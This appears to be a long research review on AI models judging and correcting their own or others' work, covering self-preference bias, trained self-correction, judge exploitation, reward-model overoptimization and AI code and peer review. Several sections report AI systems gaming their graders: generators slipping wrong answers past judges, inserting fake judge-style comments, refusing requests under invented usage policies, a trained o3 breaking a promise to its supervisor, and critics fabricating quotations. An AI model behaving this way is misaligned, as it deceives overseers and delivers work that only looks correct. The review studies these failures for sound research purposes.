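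The remaining tenth was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers over right ones 65.4% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers over right ones only about 42% of the time. Larger models generally kept more of their measured bias, the opposite of the trend Chen and colleagues reported. GPT-4, however, was less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior summaries. Some of these results are based on few examples, such as the 58 questions for Llama on MMLU.

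When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, the results were consistent with the main ones, although less precise. This check addresses the possibility that a judge prefers its own wrong answer simply because it still rates it as correct, while the replacement reaches a different wrong one. The judges were mostly older models, and the team had to use other AI models as the standard of quality for open-ended tasks.

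This criticism changes the explanation for poor self-review more than it changes the practical risk. In most of the tests, judges picked their own worse answer over a better one more than a quarter of the time. A developer who relies on such a judge will accept bad work whether the cause is bias or incompetence. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the judge is biased, hiding who wrote the work may help. If it can't answer the question, the developer needs a judge that can answer it.

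*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested how telling a judge who did the work affects its scores. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 and scored one another's choices from 1 to 7. Since every model used the same ready-made sentences, no judge could recognise its own writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, some scored their own higher and others scored theirs lower. After Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, they found no overall self-preference.

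Then they added labels, some of them false. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled as another language model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. Compared with scores given without labels, the "own" label raised scores and the other label lowered them. Choosing story elements is a matter of taste, so the effect may be smaller where a judge can check the work against facts. Even so, a developer can easily leave the label out.

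### Training a model to correct itself

Prompting had failed to produce reliable self-correction, so researchers tried to train models to do it. In the main experiment of *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash answered competition mathematics problems, was told there might be an error, and tried again. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

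Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful corrections didn't help. The model kept changing right answers to wrong ones, presumably because it had only seen examples in which the first answer was wrong. After examples of right answers left unchanged were added, it learned to change almost nothing. Another version got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the new mistakes it made itself.

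Ordinary reinforcement learning had a different problem. A model can earn a high reward on its second attempt either by improving on the first or by making the first as good as possible and repeating it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its first attempt.

The team's method, called SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second attempts while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to what they were before training. In the second stage, it earns a reward for both attempts, plus a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

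r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

With α = 2, for example, the rewards are:

| First attempt → second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The bonus heavily penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. By these totals, a model would score highest by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. This evidently did not become the main strategy, because first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

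Accuracy on the second attempt reached 64.4%, so revision now raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas before it had lowered it by 11.2. Most of this change came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In one correction, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the wrong remainder, 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, which reduced the product to 24, and then got the right answer, 3.

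With SCoRe, revising answers also raised accuracy more than sampling the same number of responses independently. With 32 responses per problem, a majority vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the responses to revise the other half before voting raised it by 10.5. The trained model needs no outside help to revise an answer, but its training depended on an answer key, and Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of revision.

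### Reflection in reasoning models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write out long reasoning before they answer. As they reason, these models often stop to check a step or go back and try another approach. In Tsui's experiments, such models had a small blind spot or none, and one corrected some kinds of mistake slightly more often in its own answers than in the user's. Reinforcement learning on final answers can encourage this behaviour because a model that catches a mistake midway earns the same reward as one that never made it.

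Much of the checking may still achieve nothing. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, call it superficial when a model re-examines its work without improving it. They count words that signal reflection and calculate

effective reflection ratio = reflections in correct responses / reflections in all responses

For a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the ratio was 0.26 on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, although the model solved 55.6% of them. The ratio doesn't show what share of the reflections were useful. If a model solves five problems with 4 reflections each and fails five harder ones with 16 each, 20 of its 100 reflections are in solved problems. Its ratio is therefore 0.2, whether all of those 20 reflections were essential or none of them helped.

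Wang and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first had it critique its own solutions and fine-tuned it on the critiques that reached the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both right answers and good reflections, and a stronger model such as GPT-4o scored the reflections. A reflection that misjudged whether a step was correct could score at most 2 out of 10. Average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after fine-tuning and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. In a smaller model, rewarding both answers and reflections worked better than rewarding either alone.

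Wang and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model critique and revise another model's AIME solutions, 23.3% of which were correct. After its revisions, 20.0% were correct before it was trained, 33.3% after fine-tuning, and 50.0% after reinforcement learning. These figures are uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 points. Working alone on the same problems, the model solved 55.6% before training and 63.1% after all of it. Even the fully trained model would therefore probably have done better to solve the problems from scratch than to revise the other model's solutions.

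## What happens when a model is repeatedly improved against its own critic?

A critic that misses some errors can still improve a single answer. Over many rounds, its misses matter more because selection and training remove only the flaws that the critic catches.

Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time, and its critic accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right, and the critic accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 180 of the 900 wrong ones. So 95 of the 275 accepted answers are right, or about 35%. In general,

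share of accepted answers that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the generator's accuracy, a is the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

This is much better than 10%, but more attempts don't improve it. Another 1,000 answers would add about 95 right and 180 wrong ones to those the critic accepts. A user who keeps asking until the critic accepts an answer has a 35% chance of getting a right one, however many attempts it takes.

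Checking each answer twice may help. If the critic has an independent 20% chance of accepting a wrong answer on each check, requiring two acceptances raises the share of accepted answers that are correct to 71%. But if it always accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers, a second check doesn't remove any of them. A critic that shares the generator's misunderstandings is closer to the second case.

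### Why more attempts stop helping

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much repeated attempts help in programming when imperfect tests decide which programs to accept. They accepted a program if it passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and counted it as correct if it also passed a much larger set. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the larger set more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One accepted program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

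More attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are right, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator gets half of the problems right 80% of the time and the other half only 2% of the time. With the critic above, 77% of accepted answers are right if the generator makes one attempt at each problem. If it makes attempts until the critic accepts one, the share falls to 52%, because every hard problem then has an accepted answer and 91% of those are wrong.

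Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free. For some models and penalties, the best number of attempts was zero.

The models are old, and better generators raise the ceiling. If a generator were right 90% of the time, 98% of the answers the same critic accepted would be right. But Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of a strong generator's errors, so f, the share of wrong answers the critic accepts, would probably rise too.

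### When the generator learns what the critic accepts

So far the generator has stayed the same. Reinforcement learning makes accepted answers more likely, including the wrong ones. If the generator learns to write wrong answers that the critic accepts 40% of the time, only 21% of accepted answers are right. A developer who sees only the critic's decisions can't distinguish this from real progress:

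| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 27.5% | 35% |
| Generator gets better | 34% | 20% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Generator slips past the critic | 10% | 40% | 45.5% | 21% |

Which flaw spreads first depends on both how often the generator produces it and how often the critic accepts it. If a flaw appears in 2% of answers and the critic accepts it 60% of the time, it is rewarded in 1.2% of answers. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of answers is rewarded less than half as often, even if the critic always accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether multiplying these two rates predicts which flaw a generator exploits first, using a small generator and seven AI judges. In all 12 of the main runs in which the generator exploited a flaw, it first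 exploited the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted only 6 of the 12. The researchers had to plant the flaws in the generator's earlier training because it hardly ever produced them naturally.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When the critic accepts a wrong answer to a hard problem, that answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Hard problems are also where a developer is most likely to lack an answer key and need a critic.

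Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small generators on school mathematics against judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, false acceptance rose from 27% to 86%. On held-out problems, the share of the smaller generator's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the generator's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

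Better judges limited the damage. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family as the 3-billion one ended up accepting 47% of the smaller generator's wrong answers, and the generator's accuracy stayed at 33%, with no measurable improvement. The wrong answers these judges accepted often looked like ordinary solutions. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the larger generator correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

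### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic account of how a score diverges from the quality it is supposed to measure. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a generator against each one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score for the generator's outputs rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

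For best-of-N sampling, they found that the true score follows

R = d × (α − β × d), with d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the generator's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the true score is 0.83 with 10 answers to choose from, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

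Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the original generator didn't raise it and worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Developers without ground truth can't see where the peak is, so they will find it hard to know when to stop.

Later work found the same problem in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that it is less clear how the amount of preference data changes the curve.

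A critic can also mislead a generator without training, if both keep working on the same text. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had one model act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave comments and a score, and the author revised the essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, whose scores fell in the last round. When the same model saw the essays one at a time, without the earlier conversation, it scored them much as people did.

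The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It was smaller with GPT-4, and people also rated GPT-4's essays more highly towards the end. Wu and Raghunathan saw scores inflate in a similar loop with a newer model, so the problem is not limited to GPT-3.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a version of the problem in which an AI system rewrote another model's prompt to earn higher scores from a judge. The system identified keywords that the judge favoured and had the model begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them.

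*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that judges that reason before scoring do better on ordinary tests, but that their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a generator trains against them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then trained generators against those judges. The generators soon exploited the judges that gave a score directly, and gpt-oss-120b's own scores for the generators' answers fell. When the judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores became very high.

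But the answers were terrible. The generator had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of an 8-billion-parameter generator trained this way to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

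### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In these experiments, a generator learns tricks that work on one judge. It might instead learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. These are hard to distinguish from each other and from honest effort, because a model whose goal is a high score behaves the same as one whose goal is to do the task well whenever the grader rewards good work.

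In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other, the two preferences were swapped. The measure is

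grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't − rate when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its programming task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

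| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary honesty test might therefore have made the late version look better if the model assumed the test rewarded honesty.

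The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports tests on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Conflicts between the other parties changed the model's behaviour comparatively little, so the trend was specific to the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. To check the method, the team measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

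Højmark and colleagues studied graders in general, so the result doesn't show that critics make this habit worse than other graders do. It still changes what a developer should expect from a new critic. In the acceptance calculation, false acceptance rises only as training happens to reward particular flaws, but a model that has learned to think about its grader could look for the new critic's weaknesses from the start.

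### Where self-judged training worked

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known success. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles, and revised them. Anthropic then trained the model on the revisions. Next, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices. The resulting assistant was less harmful, although nobody had labelled its answers for harmfulness.

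The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. They made smaller models' revisions less harmful, but large models did about as well revising without a critique. The method's success is therefore better evidence for the principles and the revisions than for the critic. People wrote the principles and still supplied the helpfulness ratings, so a model that refused everything would have scored poorly. Even so, versions trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their replies.

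In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write answers, score them and train on its own preferences. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B ranked above Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. It had also become a better judge, because the same model was being trained to do both jobs. Three rounds are too few to show that the improvement would continue, though. AlpacaEval also uses another language model as its judge, so the model could have risen in the ranking by learning what AI judges prefer.

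Follow-up work suggests where the method fails. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements, because it could learn to exploit a judge that stops improving.

The theoretical paper *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) treats the model's score for an answer as the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Training on this score makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. This helps if the most likely answer is better than the average one, but it can't correct a mistake that the model consistently gives the highest probability. Wang's generators showed a similar effect. In the first 50 steps of training against the 3-billion-parameter judge,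 the accuracy of their randomly sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 percentage points, while the accuracy of their most likely answers barely changed.

Prover-verifier games rely less on the model's own opinion. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, then trained a larger generator in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle. The helpful generator became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful generator's solutions.

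Two features of the training kept it from drifting. The helpful generator got no reward for a convincing wrong answer, because answers were graded against ground truth. The sneaky generator also kept finding weaknesses in the verifier, which the next round of training could correct. But the training also made the sneaky generator good at deceiving people, who became worse at checking its solutions.

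### How well the remedies work

The weakest evidence is for simply using a critic from a different model. A second model may not share the generator's blind spots, and Pan and colleagues found that even giving author and judge different histories helped. But Liu and colleagues found that invented usage policies worked on judges from two model families. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added outside critics that did not learn during training, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the results were no better than with no critic.

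Retraining the critic has more support. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. When the judge worked alone, the generator learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. In the other setup, the researchers also trained the same model as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge voted. If the judge cast six of its eight votes for the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

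With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a generator rewarded using an answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This fits the results of RLAC, in which a critic that kept learning found errors more reliably than a fixed one, and DeepSeek's practice of retraining its verifier as its generator improved.

The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because length alone swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to make up quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply to the critique helped the weaker judge.

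Fixing one weakness is unlikely to be enough. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a fixed rule, and the generator exploited another. Retraining may also leave old errors in place unless the new examples explicitly reject them. Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on an updated fact still confirmed the old one.

The evidence is strongest for using fresh ground truth, because it checks the work itself instead of relying on another model's opinion of it. Wang repeated the training with an answer key in place of the judge, and the larger generator's accuracy on held-out problems rose by 5.4 percentage points, though the smaller one showed no clear gain. Wu and Raghunathan's generator also improved when its reward came from an answer key and the critic only gave advice.

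When ground truth is too expensive to use for every reward, a developer can use a small amount to detect drift. In the acceptance calculation, training lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 35% to 21%, while the rising acceptance rate makes the generator look better. If an expert checked 100 accepted answers before training and 100 after, they would expect to find about 35 right before and 21 after, which would usually be enough to reveal the problem.

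## How well does AI review work on real code and scientific papers?

In real use, an AI critic's comments go to people who know the work and must decide whether to change it. Code review is the largest example. A programmer on a shared project usually submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the main code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which reads every pull request inside the company. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

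### Why the reviewer can read and run everything

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the *diff*, the lines that a change adds and removes, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how the change affects the rest of the program. Suppose a programmer changes a search function so that it returns nothing, instead of an empty list, when it finds no results. The new lines look fine, but they cause a fault in another file, where a loop still expects a list.

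OpenAI gave its reviewer the whole repository (all the project's files) and let it run code, so it can look up every place that uses the search function and try one of them. When people rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 with only the diff found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. Improving on both measures is valuable because CriticGPT could catch more bugs only by also inventing more.

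Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found that extra context made AI reviewers worse. Shown only the diff, eight models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and all eight found fewer as Kumar added whole files and other context. The two results may be compatible, because Kumar gave each model a fixed selection of context, while a reviewer with access to the repository can look up what it needs and ignore the rest.

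### When a comment is worth making

Programmers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Here are some invented comments, with every cost in minutes of a programmer's time:

| Comment | Chance it is right | Saved if right | Checking | Lost to a false alarm | Value |
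|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 80% | 60 | 5 | 10 | 41 |
| Improbable bug | 10% | 60 | 5 | 10 | −8 |
| Improbable bug that would be a disaster | 10% | 600 | 5 | 10 | 46 |
| Certain typing error in a private note | 100% | 1 | 5 | 10 | −4 |
| Probable bug that is hard to confirm | 80% | 60 | 60 | 10 | −14 |

With the costs in the top row, a comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. Even a true comment can have a negative value, as the typing error shows.

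The last row is realistic. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the report, Trębacz (2025) describes several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong. She found that the reviewer was right only after an hour of investigating. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to rate comments also struggled, because they did not maintain the code they were judging.

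A checker that supplies the reward for training a generator needs the opposite setting from one that reviews programmers' code. Nobody reads its comments, so a false alarm wastes no programmer's time, but every error it misses can earn the generator a reward. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept an over-sensitive checker for training. This checker can also use extra information about the task, while a code reviewer has to infer what the programmer wanted. The researchers warn against using one model with one setting for both jobs, because a generator trained with an over-sensitive checker may become overcautious or write in a stilted way that frustrates users.

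### What the companies' figures measure

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, the company's coding agent, writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the same errors in both tasks, and training could teach it to write code with bugs that its own review misses. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues in the two kinds of code, and they report that it remains similarly effective. But if Codex learned to write bugs that the reviewer overlooks, this comparison could easily fail to show it, because the reviewer would not comment on those bugs and authors might still act on 46% of the comments it did make.

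According to its documentation, Anthropic's similar product sends several agents to look for different kinds of bug, then checks each suspected bug against the code's actual behaviour before posting it. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the system flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem.

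InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* (2026) quotes a user who objected that Claude was both writing the code and reviewing it. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a change to a person, but this addresses the objection only if that person still reads the code. Trębacz says people at OpenAI have begun to rely on the AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe.

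Neither company's figures measure how many bugs its reviewer misses. If a change contains ten bugs and the reviewer reports two, both of which the author fixes, the acceptance rate is 100% but recall is only 20%. The figures don't establish precision either. An engineer may ignore a false comment without marking it as incorrect, or make a harmless change because that is quicker than checking whether the comment is true. OpenAI does report that fewer merged changes have needed a bug fix later, which is relevant to missed bugs, but it gives no numbers, and its code generators were improving over the same period.

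### Checking can cost less than writing

Trębacz and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer needs as much computation as the generator whose code it reads. They expected it to need less, because writing a correct change often requires a wide search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only a good guess about where it fails and a test of that guess.

One experiment used problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and varied how long GPT-5.1-Codex could think about each change. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that the code-generating model had used. More thinking mainly reduced false alarms. But as the token budget shrank, recall (the share of known problems found) fell faster on code written by a model than on code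 written by people, so a reviewer checking its own model's work may need more tokens.

This is good evidence that finding some real bugs takes less work than writing the code. It is weaker evidence that finding all of them does, because the test included only problems that a similar reviewer had already found. The test probably left out any bugs that would take a reviewer longer to find than the code took to write.

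### Independent tests of recall

Researchers can measure recall on natural bugs by starting with bugs that programmers have since fixed. They trace each bug to the pull request that introduced it and have a reviewer read that pull request without knowing what went wrong.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A company that checked only whether programmers liked the comments could have thought this reviewer was catching most of the bugs.

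Every model's recall rose, by 3 to 13 percentage points, when it critiqued and revised its own review. Intrinsic self-correction usually failed on reasoning problems, but it may work better for reviews because a model can add a bug to its list without dropping those it has already found. The revised reviews also used more computation than the single attempts.

Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, published a test with 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug had got through and someone found it later. The AI reviewers could explore the whole project, and they ranked their findings by severity. These are the percentages of bugs that four models found:

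| Model | Findings per review | All bugs, top finding only | Bugs that people caught before merging, top five findings | Bugs that people found later, top five findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36 | 59 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37 | 66 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39 | 70 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42 | 80 | 64 |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of all the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier, at a cost of about $3 per review. It found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past the original human review. But part of the improvement came from writing longer reviews. When only the top finding counts, the increase is six percentage points instead of 24. The test doesn't measure how many of the additional findings were false.

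Yang, He and colleagues estimate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They chose the pull requests so that people had caught every bug in one half and none in the other. The model found 64.2% of the bugs people had missed, so the combined figure is the average of 100% and 64.2%. A real team would reach 82.1% only if the AI's comments did not distract the human reviewers. In an earlier experiment that Yang, He and colleagues describe, AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor problems, and the developers found no more of the serious ones and saved no time.

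The reviewers did considerably worse on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, with recall falling by as much as 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the company's code were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this explained about a fifth of the difference. The models' training data may also have included some of the public projects and their later bug fixes, but it certainly didn't include the company's code. Reviewers sometimes trusted misleading code comments or descriptions of the change. Claude Opus 5 ran code in less than 10% of its steps, so it still relied mostly on reading.

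### AI feedback on human peer reviews

In peer review, experts criticise papers before a scientific journal or conference decides whether to accept them. Submissions to AI conferences have grown much faster than the number of good reviewers, and their organisers have run some of the largest experiments with AI critics.

At the ICLR 2025 conference, an AI critic read the human reviews and suggested how to improve them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. Five instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5 worked on each eligible review: two drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs saw the feedback,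 and the reviewer could ignore it.

In one case, a reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" After feedback that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, a question the existing results did not answer.

Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. They adopted 12,222 suggestions, by an AI model's count. Two researchers compared old and new versions of 100 reviews by people who had adopted most of the suggestions they received. Without knowing which version was which, the researchers preferred the new one 89% of the time, but this figure doesn't describe the average effect because of how the reviews were selected. The papers' acceptance rate did not change significantly.

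The random assignment makes this strong evidence that AI feedback leads people to write more specific reviews, but weak evidence that the critic can find scientific errors. Most of the critic's comments asked reviewers to be clearer. It rarely objected that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the mistake.

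### AI reviews of every paper at a conference

The organisers of AAAI-26 gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, from its main argument to its significance. It could search for related work and run code to check calculations, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. The reviews cost less than a dollar each, were clearly labelled as AI-generated, gave no score and did not replace any human reviewer.

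Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating a human or an AI review from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues and for making technical errors themselves. About half of the reviewers and organisers who responded thought the AI had missed something a person would have caught, and 14% said the AI review had changed their opinion of the paper.

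People chose whether to respond, and authors, who were more enthusiastic than reviewers, may like a review better if it cannot recommend rejection. Biswas and colleagues therefore tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It found 64% of them, while the same model with a single prompt found 43%. It did best on correctness errors (76%) and worst on false or exaggerated claims about a paper's significance (45%). The stage that checked significance had found 53% of those claims, but the system left some of them out of the final review.

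### Are the criticisms right and important?

To judge individual criticisms, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each one was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. These are three of the results, in per cent:

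| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms met all three standards. This comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.2, because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms of a paper, while people could make any number. A person who adds ten minor but correct criticisms to five important ones lowers their share without making the review less useful.

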